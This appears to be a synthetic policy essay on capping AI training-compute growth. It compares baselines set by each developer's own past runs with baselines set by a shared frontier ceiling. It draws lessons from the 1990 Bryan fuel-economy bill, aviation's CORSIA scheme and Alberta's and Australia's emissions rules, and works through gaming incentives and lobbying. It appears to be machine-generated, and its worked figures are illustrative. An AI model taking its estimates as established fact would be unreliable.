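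Senator Bryan's fuel-economy bill would have required a 20% improvement by 1995 and 40% by 2001. On 25 September 1990, senators voted 57 to 42 to end debate, three votes short of the 60 needed, as the Los Angeles Times' *Tighter Auto Fuel-Economy Rules Blocked in Senate* (1990) reported. Bryan tried again in January 1991 with the U.S. Senate's *S. 279* (1991), which Congress never enacted. It took each company's average fuel economy for model year 1988 as its baseline and required a 20% improvement from 1996 and 40% from 2001.

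The obvious objection was that the most efficient companies would face the hardest targets. A carmaker that averaged 27.5 miles per gallon in 1988 would have had to reach 33 by 1996, while Toyota, at 32.6, would have had to reach about 39. In the Los Angeles Times article *Bill Would Hike Fuel Economy* (1991), John Koenig, a product planning manager at Toyota's American sales company, said the bill was "obviously targeted against the imports", which had done a better job of developing economical cars.

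He was partly right. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, examined the complaint in *Improving Automobile Fuel Economy* (October 1991). It found that Toyota's smaller cars explained about 12 points of its 18% advantage in fuel economy over General Motors, with the rest presumably due to technology, design and performance. So the bill would have penalised some Japanese companies for past effort, but much less than the raw figures suggested. Companies that had done little would have gained, because they still had cheap improvements left to make.

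The agency's second objection, which bears more directly on entrenchment, was that a 1988 baseline would have held each company to the kind of car it sold that year. Japanese companies were then moving into larger and more luxurious cars, and Koenig thought Toyota would probably have to abandon its Lexus LS400. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that people might view the bill as anticompetitive. A decade later, the National Academies wrote that such a rule locks manufacturers into their relative positions and is generally the most costly way to meet an environmental standard, and that the lesson manufacturers learn from it seems to be that "it is better to lag than to lead".

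For AI, the closest match to Toyota is a developer that got good results from little compute or held back on purpose. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model is the kind of restraint a pacing law should encourage. But if such a delay pushed a run past the cut-off date, the developer's baseline would be its previous run. If that run was a fifth the size of the delayed one, the developer would lose four years of permitted growth at 50% a year. No carmaker faced this risk, because fuel economy is averaged over a whole year's sales. Frontier training runs are few and large, so a few weeks can decide which one sets the baseline.

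### The case for the rule

The best argument for an own-run baseline is that it limits sudden jumps by every developer, not only the leader. Under a shared baseline, D may go from 10 units to 150 in a single step. Its staff would be handling a system fifteen times larger than any they had trained, with security and safety practices built for smaller systems. Under its own baseline, D can go only to 15, which gives it a chance to find problems before they become large. The argument is weaker if the main danger is a capability nobody has seen before, because A has already trained a model ten times the size of D's, and both baselines limit A equally.

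This kind of cap also disrupts existing operations least. No developer has to scale back, and a company that makes small specialised models can carry on without needing a category of its own. The Office of Technology Assessment thought Bryan's approach was better than the uniform standard in this respect because it accounted for differences between companies' fleets. It also thought the approach was easy to explain. But a developer that planned to catch up would find the cap very disruptive, so how disruptive the cap seems depends on whether one looks at companies' current operations or their plans.

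Finally, the rule may win over incumbents, who have the most money to fight it and whose cooperation a regulator needs for records and inspections. Governments have often given free allowances to existing polluters for this reason, including in the early years of EU emissions trading. But Detroit lobbied hard against the Bryan bill, even though its formula was easier on Detroit than a flat standard of equal ambition would have been. Japanese and other foreign carmakers also lobbied against the bill, because the formula was hard on efficient companies. In the sample industry, A might accept an own-run baseline, but only if it already expected some cap, and B, C and D would have good reason to object.

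### Remedies for an inflated baseline

The simplest remedy is a cut-off date from before anyone knew of the proposal, because a developer can't enlarge a run it has already finished. The Bryan bill used model year 1988 as its baseline, which came before the first version of the bill, so no carmaker could have changed its average fuel economy in response.

This is harder in AI because old figures go out of date quickly. OpenAI floated a limit on compute growth in February 2023, and a baseline from before then would be several hundred times too small today if the trend of fivefold growth a year has held. The end of 2025 is more practical, since proposals became mainstream only in the summer of 2026. If the rule took effect at the end of 2027, the regulator could multiply every developer's 2025 figure by the same factor, such as 25 for two years of fivefold growth. This would update the baselines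 without rewarding anything a developer did after 2025. It would be unfair to developers that have grown faster than the industry since then, and generous to those that have stalled. Records from 2025 will also be worse than records kept for the purpose, though a developer's largest run is probably what it documented best that year.

Averaging over several years does little to reduce the effect of one inflated run when runs are growing quickly, because the latest run dominates the average. Suppose A's largest runs in three successive years were 4, 20 and 100 units, for an average of about 41. If A inflates the last run to 140, the average rises by 32%, to about 55, and the head start only falls from ten months to just over eight. In a steady industry, a three-year average would cut the effect of the inflated run to a third.

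A geometric mean (the cube root of the three runs multiplied together) solves this. It rises from 20 to about 22.4, which is worth a little over three months. The regulator would then have to scale every developer's figure up again by a common factor, and write a separate rule for developers with fewer than three years of runs, because a single zero makes the mean zero.

Excluding unusual runs wouldn't catch a 40% increase, because an increase of that size isn't unusual. The 90% interval around Epoch AI's growth trend runs from fourfold to sixfold a year, and the top of that range is 50% above the bottom. An exclusion could catch cruder tricks, such as a huge run that the developer abandons or a model that it never uses. It would probably be more useful to let a developer replace an unusually small figure when it can show that it delayed a run for safety reasons. But every exception gives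 companies something to lobby for, so a drafter would want very few.

Penalties deter false reports much better than they deter real but oversized runs, which are legal when they happen. The AI Futures Project suggests that if the government is willing to impose harsh penalties, whistleblower interviews and protections could be enough to verify how a company uses its compute, though auditors with extensive access would be better. The lower the chance of detection, the larger the fine must be. If the regulator detects one false baseline in four and corrects those it finds, the fine must be more than three times the gain from an undetected one. For an oversized run, a regulator can at most look for internal documents showing that the developer enlarged it to raise the baseline, and subtract the excess.

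A minimum allowance would also reduce the incentive for small developers to inflate their baselines. The Bryan bill had a floor of 27.5 miles per gallon and a ceiling of 40 for 1996, so that companies with very low or very high baselines didn't have to improve by exactly 20%. If every developer with a small baseline were allowed at least 30 units in the first year, D would gain nothing that year from inflating its 10-unit run unless it more than doubled it. The floor wouldn't change the incentive for A or B, whose runs matter most.

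If the baseline updates, an early cut-off date protects only the first year's allowance, because every later run sets a new baseline. A regulator that wants to use an early cut-off date should therefore credit each developer with the compute it was permitted to use, so that nothing it trains after the start can raise its later allowances.

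## Caps that follow a shared frontier

Under a shared-frontier baseline, every developer has the same cap, regardless of its own record. A developer that delayed a run or got good results from little compute therefore doesn't face a lower cap later. The regulator still has to decide what to base that cap on.

### Two kinds of shared ceiling

A record-based ceiling follows the largest run that anyone has carried out so far. If g is the growth limit,

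ceiling next year = largest run by anyone so far × (1 + g)

A scheduled ceiling follows a path that the regulator publishes before the rule begins. If S is the starting figure and t is the number of years since the start,

ceiling in year t = S × (1 + g)ᵗ

With g at 50% and S at 100 units, both formulas cap every developer in the sample industry at 150 units in the first year. The combined largest runs of A, B, C and D could therefore triple under a 50% growth cap, from 200 units to 600, compared with 300 under own-run baselines. This could happen only once, because after all four reach the ceiling, their total can grow no faster than the ceiling does.

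The two ceilings differ when nobody trains up to the limit. If the largest run in the first year is only 120 units, the second-year ceiling is 180 if it is based on the record, but 225 if it follows the schedule, regardless of actual runs. A record-based ceiling therefore prolongs any natural slowdown, while a scheduled one may stop constraining developers if growth slows for other reasons, such as a shortage of chips.

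A ceiling based on the industry record should rise once a year rather than after every run, as should a baseline that updates with a developer's own runs. Otherwise, developers could take turns raising the ceiling.

A record-based ceiling also reveals the size of the leader's largest run. Anyone who knows that the ceiling is 150 and the growth limit is 50% can work out that the largest run was 100. Developers rarely publish that number, and outside estimates differ. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian version of a New York Times article, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. That is about twice the figure for Grok 4, the largest run on Epoch AI's list. At 50% a year, a twofold difference equals 21 months of permitted growth, so a regulator would need audited records from any developer that might have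 done the largest run. A scheduled ceiling needs a figure only once, and it can be a round number.

### Who can raise the ceiling

Under its own baseline, D could double its allowance with ten extra units of training. Under a record-based ceiling, D would have to train more than 100 units to raise the ceiling, and B would have to enlarge its 60-unit run by more than two-thirds. A is therefore the developer best placed to raise it. If A enlarges its last run before the cut-off from 100 units to 140, the ceiling becomes 210 instead of 150, and everyone gets the ten-month head start that A alone would have had under an own-run baseline.

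How much A gains from a higher ceiling depends on which other developers can grow enough to use it. Suppose every developer could grow fivefold in a year if the law allowed it. A could then reach 500 units, B 300, C 150 and D 50. Under a ceiling of 150, A, B and C would all end the year at 150. Under a ceiling of 210, A and B would reach 210 while C stayed at 150, so B would gain the same lead over C as A without having paid to raise the ceiling. But if no other developer could reach even 150 units, A would keep the whole benefit and have as much reason to inflate the baseline as before.

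In the earlier example, making A's run 40% larger paid for itself if the head start was worth more than $20 million a month. If sharing the head start leaves A with a quarter of its value, an exclusive head start would have to be worth more than $80 million a month for the larger run to pay for itself. That should deter some developers, but it may not deter one with a compute budget as large as OpenAI's.

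Sharing the gain could also encourage developers to coordinate. Under own-run baselines, the four developers would need a combined 80 extra units to move the whole industry up by 40%. Under a record-based ceiling, a single run with 40 extra units would be enough, and the firms that benefit could share the cost. A and B could also pool the compute for their planned runs to train one 160-unit model, which would raise the ceiling to 240 without any additional compute. Counting partners as one developer, the natural defence against splitting, would make this easier. A drafter would have to exclude joint runs from the record.

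On balance, sharing a frontier probably weakens the motive to make an oversized run. Each firm would rather that another made it, because the firm that does may also release its model later than it otherwise would. But with only two or three developers near the top, a deal wouldn't be hard to arrange.

Once the rule is in force, any developer that can afford 150 units can set the next record. This removes the penalty for training less. If A stays at 100 units to finish safety tests while B trains 150, both may train 225 the year after. The rule also means A can't slow the industry by holding back alone.

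Training runs don't affect a scheduled ceiling, so firms can change it only by lobbying over the starting figure, the growth rate and the dates. If the ceiling rises 50% a year, a starting figure 10% higher gives everyone at the ceiling almost three extra months of growth. If the frontier is growing fivefold a year, delaying the start by six months more than doubles the starting figure, which is equivalent to about two years of permitted growth. Developers near the frontier would all want the same changes, so they would probably lobby together, whereas with own-run baselines each would argue for its own exception.

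### The 0.2 orders of magnitude target

The clearest scheduled ceiling so far is Nardo's target of March 2023, which allows growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude, or 58%, a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the limit for any model trained in year Y is

log₁₀(limit in FLOP) = 24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)

The cap starts at 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, roughly the size of the largest training runs at the time, according to Nardo's reading of Epoch AI's data. It then rises a hundredfold every decade and reaches about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2050.

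Nardo deliberately chose a date more than a year in the past. If the schedule started from the day of the negotiation, anyone who wanted a looser limit would have a reason to prolong the negotiation.

The researcher Jaime Sevilla suggested the 58% growth rate, which matches the pace of machine learning before AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the current boom in 2012. Nardo argues that going faster brings little benefit because the economy needs five to ten years to absorb a shock on the scale of ChatGPT. That range is a rough guess, and the case for 58% rather than 30% or 100% is thin. But Nardo wanted a simple figure like the 2°C target in the Paris climate agreement, which people could support for different reasons and pursue through different policies, and wasn't trying to prove that a particular number was right.

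The target is also much stricter than it looks, because Nardo suggests applying it to an "effective training footprint" rather than to raw FLOP. The footprint includes the compute behind any earlier model that a developer builds on. If a major innovation cuts the FLOP needed for a given score by some factor, the regulator multiplies the footprint by the same factor. If this adjustment covered all the improvement in methods, at the threefold yearly rate that Barnett cites, raw FLOP would have to fall by almost half every year to limit the footprint's growth to 58%.

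Even without that adjustment, the industry has far exceeded the schedule's limits. Nardo calculated that the schedule would have delayed GPT-4's release from March 2023 to March 2029. The limit for 2026 is 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by Bhatia's estimate GPT-6 Astra used almost 160 times as much. The schedule wouldn't permit a run of that size until 2037.

In the comments on Nardo's post, one reader objected that the ceiling had to start from where the frontier already was. Otherwise, the reader argued, every developer without its own GPT-4 would be agreeing to second-class status until 2029. A shared ceiling set below existing models would also entrench the leaders, because developers already above it could go on selling models that the others may not build. Nardo replied that the ceiling was a target, not a policy, and that the 2°C target had helped countries to coordinate despite similar problems.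 That is a reasonable defence of a target, but it doesn't help someone drafting a law. An end-of-2025 baseline, scaled up for later growth, would remove the reward for delay without putting the ceiling below existing models.

Another reader asked why the target should include any growth at all. The reader pointed out that climate targets don't build in a fixed amount of warming per decade, and preferred a moratorium until people understood AI systems better.

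### Unused hardware

The most persistent objection was that the target would create a compute overhang, a stock of chips that could support much larger runs than the law allows. One commenter on Nardo's post reasoned that AI had been growing unusually fast because it was taking a rising share of the world's computing power. If training runs grew only as fast as computing in general, AI's share would never rise, and a large overhang would persist. Someone could then use the spare chips to jump ahead of everyone else. The commenter suggested capping growth well below the current rate but slightly above Moore's law, so that the gap would slowly close.

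Nardo responded that the target doubles every 18 months, which is already faster than the number of transistors on a chip (about every two years under Moore's law) and the computation per unit of energy (lately every 2.6 years). Another commenter thought that people should look for ways to live with an overhang, since stopping defectors might be easier than making very powerful AI safe on a short deadline.

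Nardo's comparison leaves out the number of chips, which is growing as the chips themselves improve. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the ceiling grew by 58% a year, the ratio of the world's capacity to the largest legal run would roughly double every year and be about nine times as large after three. Much of that capacity would be busy serving customers, but assembling enough chips for an illegal run would still get easier.

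Calero thinks the overhang matters mainly for enforcement. As it grows, more companies and countries can afford to break the cap, and each gains more by doing so. A rising cap relieves some of this pressure, which a complete pause doesn't. A long-lasting cap may also reduce demand for chips and so slow the overhang's growth, though Calero is unsure how much.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a cap leads to faster progress later only if developers evade it or governments suddenly lift it, and only if progress can then catch up. A full catch-up is unlikely because developers learn from each run. A developer would do better on a run of 10²⁸ FLOP if it had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. The post therefore argues that a gradually rising ceiling is better than one that simply expires. This answer works fairly well if the schedule lasts, but a schedule that runs to 2050 would have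 to stay in force through many elections.

Calero argues that a slowdown is most useful in what he calls the critical window, when AI is close enough to dangerous capabilities for preparation to work well but hasn't yet reached them. A cap that ends just before the window could leave less time inside it than no cap at all. Nobody knows in advance when the window will open, so one option Calero suggests is a trajectory based on forecasts that applies unless a central body overrides it. That is safer than a fixed schedule, but each possible override gives developers another chance to lobby.

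### How many models are near the frontier

Some proposals use the largest training run to decide which models need oversight, rather than to limit their size. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) compared these thresholds with fixed ones, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act. They projected total AI compute, assumed 30–40% of it would go to training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

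| Threshold | What the forecast counts | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | All models released by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | All models released by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| At least a tenth of the largest run | New models in each year, 2025–2028 | 14–16 | 6–35 |

The table makes the contrast look larger than it is, because its figures for the fixed thresholds include every model so far, while those for the relative threshold include only a single year's models. The median yearly number of new models above 10²⁵ FLOP still more than doubles, from about 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028, while the number near the frontier stays about the same.

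However, the stability comes largely from the assumptions. Kumar and Manning fix the spread of model sizes relative to the largest model and draw the largest model's share of training compute from the same range every year, so the count near the top could hardly change. The real count was less steady, at 7, 19, 16 and 11 from 2020 to 2023.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats the number of models above a tenth of the largest run as an input, and its three scenarios for 2030 put that number at 3, 11 and 56. It also projects that fixed thresholds would capture rapidly growing numbers of models, with more than 200 above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2030, so a regulator would have to raise the thresholds or cope with the extra work. There is therefore strong evidence against a fixed threshold, but only weak evidence that one set relative to the largest run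 would keep a regulator's workload constant.

Both forecasts assume that the largest runs will keep growing rapidly. If a growth cap slows those runs while smaller developers keep growing, more models will end up near the frontier, and a regulator that planned for 15 a year could easily get twice as many.

### Followers catch up

That bunching is the main objection to a shared ceiling. In a note to his proposal for capping each company's R&D compute, Calero warns that such caps "would only bind leaders, letting more followers converge", and that this is worse for some types of risk. AI Impacts likewise says that caps on training runs can use up the leading developers' lead time.

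The effect is large in the sample industry, again assuming that each developer grows fivefold a year until it reaches the ceiling, which rises by 50% a year.

| Developer | Largest run now | After one year, no cap | After one year, shared ceiling | After two years, no cap | After two years, shared ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 500 | 150 | 2,500 | 225 |
| B | 60 | 300 | 150 | 1,500 | 225 |
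| C | 30 | 150 | 150 | 750 | 225 |
| D | 10 | 50 | 50 | 250 | 225 |

Without a cap, A's run is still ten times the size of D's after two years. With the shared ceiling, they are equal. If m is the factor by which a follower grows each year, the time it takes to reach the ceiling is

time = ln(leader's run / follower's run) / ln(m / (1 + g))

For D, this is ln(10) / ln(5 / 1.5), or 23 months. If the ceiling tripled every year instead of rising by 50%, D would need four and a half years. So the stricter the cap, the sooner the followers catch up. The 50% ceiling binds only the leaders at first, but it binds all four developers by the end of the second year. By then A has lost its lead in compute, though it may still have better methods.

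Convergence is worse for risks that depend on the least careful developer. If thieves could use a stolen model to build a weapon, every additional company with such a model gives them another target. If each company had an independent 5% chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 5% with one company at the frontier and about 19% with four. The risk that a company releases a dangerous model by mistake, or loses control of one, grows in the same way. Getting four companies to agree to stop is also harder than getting one to stop.

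The effect on racing is less clear. A developer with a long lead can use some of it for safety tests, and a shared cap takes that lead away. But the cap also prevents rivals from training anything much larger while the leader is testing, so the leader has less need for a lead. Competition would probably shift towards better methods, which the cap doesn't limit.

Convergence is better for avoiding concentration of power. If only A can build the most capable systems, A's managers, or a government that controls them, could gain an advantage that nobody can challenge. Four developers of similar strength can compete for customers and check one another's safety claims on comparable models. A flaw in A's training methods is also less likely to affect every powerful system in use. Lower prices from competition would be good for customers but could speed up job losses.

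If a danger appears only above a certain amount of compute, convergence makes no difference until a developer reaches that amount. Under a shared ceiling, several developers could then reach it within months of each other. A government that expects a dangerous capability soon and doubts the smaller developers' security therefore has good reason to fear convergence, while one more worried about a single company or state pulling ahead of everyone else has reason to want it.

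## Schemes that moved between firm and sector baselines: aviation, Alberta and Australia

Climate regulators have also had to choose between a firm's own record and an industry-wide figure, and several have changed their approach. International aviation planned to give airlines' own records increasing weight, then largely dropped the plan. Alberta replaced each plant's own record with an industry standard, then partly reversed the change. Australia is moving from each facility's own record to an industry-wide figure over seven years.

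### Aviation's two growth factors

The Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA) is the closest parallel to a compute growth cap because it regulates growth in emissions. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, adopted it in 2016. Airlines may emit as much as they like, but they must buy credits from projects that cut emissions elsewhere to cover the industry's emissions above a baseline. The scheme therefore needs a rule for dividing the cost among airlines.

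ICAO's *Report of the Executive Committee on Agenda Item 17* (2025) sets out the formula, which in simplified notation is

credits owed = airline's emissions × (sector weight × sector growth factor + own weight × own growth factor)

Both growth factors have the same form:

growth factor = (emissions this year − baseline emissions) / emissions this year

The sector factor uses the emissions of all airlines on the routes the scheme covers, and the own factor uses one airline's emissions on those routes. Each factor is the share of current emissions above the baseline, not the percentage growth since the baseline. An airline whose emissions are now double its baseline has an own factor of 0.5.

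If all the weight is on the sector factor, every airline buys credits for the same percentage of its emissions, even if it hasn't grown. Each airline pays for its own growth if the weight is all on its individual factor instead. The total bill is the same either way, as long as every airline has a baseline.

The original plan was to start with the sector factor and move towards the own factor. ICAO (2016) proposed the weights in the middle column below, though some states already had doubts about the later weights. ICCT (2021), a transport research group, lists the same figures. In 2022 ICAO's assembly of member states changed them to those in the right column, according to EASA's *Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA)*.

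| Period | Sector / own weight, 2016 plan | Sector / own weight since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2029 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| 2030–2032 | At most 80 / at least 20 | 100 / 0 |
| 2033–2035 | At most 30 / at least 70 | 85 / 15 |

### What the weights do to a fast and a slow airline

Suppose two airlines each emitted 10 million tonnes of CO₂ in 2019. Under the current rules, each has a baseline of 85% of that, or 8.5 million tonnes. By the mid-2030s, one still emits 10 million tonnes and the other emits 20 million. Their individual growth factors, the share of each airline's current emissions above its baseline, are 0.15 and 0.575. If the whole sector emits 25% more than in 2019, the sector factor is (1.25 − 0.85) / 1.25, or 0.32.

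| Sector / own weight | Slow airline owes (million tonnes) | Fast airline owes (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 3.2 (32% of its emissions) | 6.4 (32%) |
| 80 / 20 | 2.9 (29%) | 7.4 (37%) |
| 30 / 70 | 2.0 (20%) | 10.0 (50%) |
| 85 / 15 | 2.9 (29%) | 7.2 (36%) |
| 0 / 100, for comparison | 1.5 (15%) | 11.5 (58%) |

For 2033–2035, the 2022 decision reduces the credits the fast-growing airline must buy by about 2.8 million tonnes a year and increases the slow-growing airline's by about 0.9 million. It also makes growth much cheaper. An airline that emitted one more tonne would have owed about 0.8 of a credit under the 2016 weights, but owes about 0.4 under the new ones. Other airlines bear most of the rest through a slightly higher sector factor.

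ICAO's technical committee had modelled the old weights in *Analyses in Support of the 2022 CORSIA Periodic Review* (2022). A large airline growing 3% a year would have had to offset 33% of its international emissions between 2021 and 2035, and a mid-sized one growing 12% a year only 26%. The large airline's share was higher because the scheme covered 90% of its emissions and only half of the other's. As a share of covered emissions, the figures are roughly 37% and 52%, so the faster-growing airline had the heavier obligation, as in the example. Both airlines are hypothetical, so the gap mostly confirms the arithmetic.

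### Who wanted which weights

The outcome favoured the fast-growing airlines. Eight Arab states, including Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, asked the 2022 assembly to remove the own factor entirely. In ICAO's *The Views of the Authors on CORSIA Review*, they argued that large, mature airlines tend to grow slowly and smaller ones quickly, so the own factor would make competitors on the same route pay different amounts and would burden small airlines most. The 54 African states in the African Civil Aviation Commission (AFCAC) also asked for its removal, to avoid an unfair burden on developing countries.

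The arithmetic is correct, but a sector baseline helps fast-growing airlines of any size, not only small ones. Emirates and Qatar Airways grew quickly to become two of the largest long-haul airlines in the world, and they have the same interest in a sector baseline as a fast-growing start-up.

In theory, slow-growing airlines had the opposite interest. But their trade association, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), also represents fast-growing airlines, and it didn't campaign for the factor based on each airline's own growth. IATA (2022) suggested adjusting the factor to settle a different complaint. Some states thought the pandemic had upset the original bargain, because airlines would now owe less than expected in the early, voluntary years and about as much as expected in the later, mandatory ones.

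In the sample industry, B, C and D correspond to the fast growers. If they have enough votes, a baseline based on each developer's own runs may not last, even after everyone has agreed to it. They would have less of an advantage in a national legislature than at ICAO, because an AI developer that hasn't grown yet has few employees and no government of its own to represent it.

### A baseline set in advance, and the pandemic

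The baseline itself also changed. In 2016 ICAO chose the average of 2019 and 2020, which were still in the future, saying proper monitoring would take time to set up. According to EDF, an American environmental group, ICAO did this despite warnings about the risks of using future base years. A compute regulator that waits for verified records would run the same risks.

CORSIA's original rules gave airlines a meaningful incentive to inflate their baselines. One extra tonne emitted in 2019 would have raised an airline's two-year average by half a tonne. With the airline's own record weighted at 20% for three years and 70% for another three, that would have saved it 1.35 credits. Under the present rules it would save about 0.4 of a credit. Even the larger saving probably wouldn't have justified the expense, because emitting a tonne of CO₂ takes about a third of a tonne of jet fuel, which costs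 much more than the credits saved a decade later. Flying empty planes has no other benefit for an airline, but an AI developer that enlarges a training run also gets a better model. CORSIA is therefore weak evidence that AI developers wouldn't inflate their baselines.

Then the pandemic grounded most of the world's aircraft. According to Transport & Environment (2022), another environmental group, international aviation emitted 606 million tonnes in 2019 and 265 million in 2020, so the planned two-year average would have been only 71.9% of the 2019 figure. The average was meant to guard against disruption, but according to Airlines for America (2020), the trade group for US airlines, ICAO had in mind small events, such as a volcanic eruption that stops air traffic in one region. Averaging two years does little to offset a shock that halves traffic worldwide for a whole year.

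In June 2020 ICAO's council switched the baseline to 2019 emissions alone for the first three years of the scheme. Before the 2022 assembly, IATA wanted to keep that baseline until 2035. It pointed out that analysts in 2016 had expected emissions to be higher in 2020 than in 2019, so the 2019 figure was already slightly stricter than the original deal. Environmental groups wanted to return to the two-year average, as GreenAir News reported. The council settled on 85% of 2019 emissions from 2024, and IATA came to support this during the assembly.

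ICAO's *CORSIA Annual Sector’s Growth Factor (SGF)* (2025) provides figures for a rough estimate of the choice's effect. It gives covered emissions of 361.2 million tonnes for 2024, against a baseline of 305.5 million. Dividing the baseline by 0.85 gives 359.4 million tonnes for 2019 on the same routes. The last row is based on the assumption that emissions on covered routes fell by the same percentage in 2020 as emissions from international aviation overall.

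| Baseline | Sector growth factor, 2024 | Credits owed by all airlines (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2019 | 0.5% | 1.7 |
| 85% of 2019 (the actual rule) | 15.4% | 55.6 |
| Average of 2019 and 2020 | About 28% | About 103 |

People defended all three baselines in good faith, though the strictest would have required airlines to supply about sixty times as many credits as the loosest. The dispute went much as one would expect under a shared ceiling. Fast-growing and slow-growing airlines had different interests in the weights, but the baseline affected them all in the same direction, and they lobbied together on it.

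CORSIA sensibly has ICAO recalculate the sector baseline whenever more countries join, so that emissions and the baseline always cover the same routes. Thome (2026), in *CORSIA*, reprints an IATA estimate that airlines will owe between 169.5 and 214.8 million tonnes of credits for 2024–2026. The 2026 figure is lower than the 2025 figure partly because Dominica and Viet Nam joined, which raised the baseline. Airline mergers and splits are harder to handle. In 2025 India asked ICAO for more guidance on them, and ICAO agreed to develop it, though airlines' own growth factor won't apply until 2033.

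A compute cap can't simply copy a sector growth factor, because the factor isn't known until the year is over. ICAO published the 2024 factor on 31 October 2025 and revised it in December. That delay is workable for airlines, which have until January 2028 to hand over their credits for 2024–2026. But a developer that learns ten months after the year ends that the industry grew too much can't undo its training runs. A sector factor would work for a fee on compute growth, or for a scheme in which developers buy allowances afterwards, but a legal limit on the size of a run has to be known before the run starts.

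### Alberta: from own record to benchmark to either

Alberta, Canada's main oil-producing province, has used three systems since 2007. All three limit emissions intensity (emissions per unit of output), so a growing plant may emit more in total. A plant above its limit can pay into a provincial fund or buy credits, and a plant below its limit earns credits it can sell.

The first system, the Specified Gas Emitters Regulation, took effect in July 2007. It required existing plants that emitted more than 100,000 tonnes a year to cut their emissions intensity to 12% below their own 2003–2005 average. The province raised the required cut to 15% in 2016 and 20% in 2017, and raised the price of paying into the fund from 15 to 30 Canadian dollars a tonne.

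Like the Bryan bill, the rule used base years that were already over, but it also penalised past efforts to cut emissions. The dirtier of two plants making the same product got the looser limit. In 2015, a government panel led by the economist Andrew Leach reviewed the policy and recommended a common standard for each product instead.

Alberta introduced product benchmarks in January 2018 with the Carbon Competitiveness Incentive Regulation. A typical benchmark was 80% of the average emissions intensity of all Alberta plants making the product, though some were based on the best performers. The government mainly wanted to reward plants that were cleaner than their competitors and to keep an incentive for all plants to improve, while still protecting firms that compete with producers elsewhere.

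The third system, TIER (Technology Innovation and Emissions Reduction), replaced it in January 2020 after a change of government. The new government wanted lower costs for industry and objected to holding old and new plants to one standard. Most plants can now use the less strict of two limits, either 10% below their own average intensity for 2013–2015 or a high-performance benchmark based on the average of the cleanest 10% of plants. Limits based on a plant's own record tightened by one percentage point a year from 2021, and the province raised this to two points from 2023.

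Suppose a clean plant emits 0.6 tonnes per unit of output and a dirty plant emits 1.0. They produce equal amounts, and neither has changed since the base years. The clean plant sets the high-performance benchmark.

| System | Clean plant's limit | Clean plant owes per unit | Dirty plant's limit | Dirty plant owes per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own record, 2007 (12%) | 0.528 | 0.072 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
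| Own record, 2017 (20%) | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Product benchmark, 2018 | 0.64 | Earns 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Less strict of the two, 2020 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The benchmark rewards the clean plant for improvements it made long before the scheme and almost doubles the dirty plant's bill. The 2020 choice then cuts that bill by nearly three-quarters, to half of what it was in 2017. The clean plant loses its credits but is still better off than it would be under its own record. When each firm picks the rule that suits it, the combined limit is higher than if either rule applied to everyone.

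The 2018 change met enough resistance that Alberta phased in the extra cost for most products over three years. TIER took effect before the last step, so the plants making those products never faced the full benchmark.

Electricity is the main exception and the best evidence that benchmarks have an effect. From 2018, every power station had the same limit of 0.37 tonnes per megawatt-hour, about what a very efficient gas plant emits. In 2017, when each plant's limit was 20% below its own record, a coal plant emitting one tonne per megawatt-hour owed about 6 dollars per megawatt-hour. Under the benchmark, it owed almost 19 dollars at the same carbon price. TIER kept the common limit for electricity, with no option to use a plant's own record. The province's last coal-fired units stopped burning coal in 2024.

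Cheap gas and rules that would have closed the coal plants by 2030 also contributed, so the benchmark was only part of the cause. But the threefold increase in cost came entirely from changing the baseline. Results under the first system were weaker. Companies met much of their obligation by paying into the fund or buying credits, and Alberta's total emissions kept rising as the oil sands grew.

If applied to compute, Alberta's choice between two limits would work much like a minimum allowance. Small developers would no longer have a reason to inflate their baselines, but developer A still would.

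### Australia: seven years from one baseline to the other

Australia's Safeguard Mechanism began in July 2016 and covers industrial facilities that emit more than 100,000 tonnes a year. The first baselines were generally each facility's highest annual emissions between 2009–10 and 2013–14. Facilities could not raise their baselines by emitting more, because those years had already passed, but using the highest of the five years set nearly every baseline above the facility's average. For example, a facility with annual emissions of 90, 110, 95, 100 and 105 would have had a baseline of 110, though its average was 100.

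Facilities could also apply for a new baseline, in many cases using their own production forecasts. A facility could therefore inflate its baseline by predicting growth, without actually emitting more. Combined baselines ended up well above actual emissions, and few facilities had to do much to comply. Covered emissions rose from about 131 million tonnes in 2016–17 to about 139 million in 2022–23, partly because new gas projects started up.

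An own-run baseline is also a maximum, since it is set by the developer's largest past run. It would leave less slack than Australia's baselines did, because frontier runs grow so fast that the largest is usually the latest. But a developer that made one very large run and then went back to smaller ones, as OpenAI did after GPT-4.5, would still have slack.

The government reformed the scheme from July 2023. Each existing facility's baseline now follows its output and combines two intensities:

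baseline = output × (own weight × own intensity + industry weight × industry-average intensity) × decline factor

The decline factor falls each year by 4.9% of the original level until 2029–30. The government set a facility's own intensity using five past years, leaving out the highest and lowest. This is a reasonable way to limit the effect of one odd year in a steady industry, but it would fail badly for AI, because leaving out the highest year would remove the only training run that resembles what a developer does now.

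The last two columns of the table show the permitted emissions per unit for two invented facilities in an industry with an average intensity of 1.0. The clean facility's own intensity is 0.8 and the dirty one's is 1.2.

| Year | Own / industry weight | Decline factor | Clean facility's limit | Dirty facility's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
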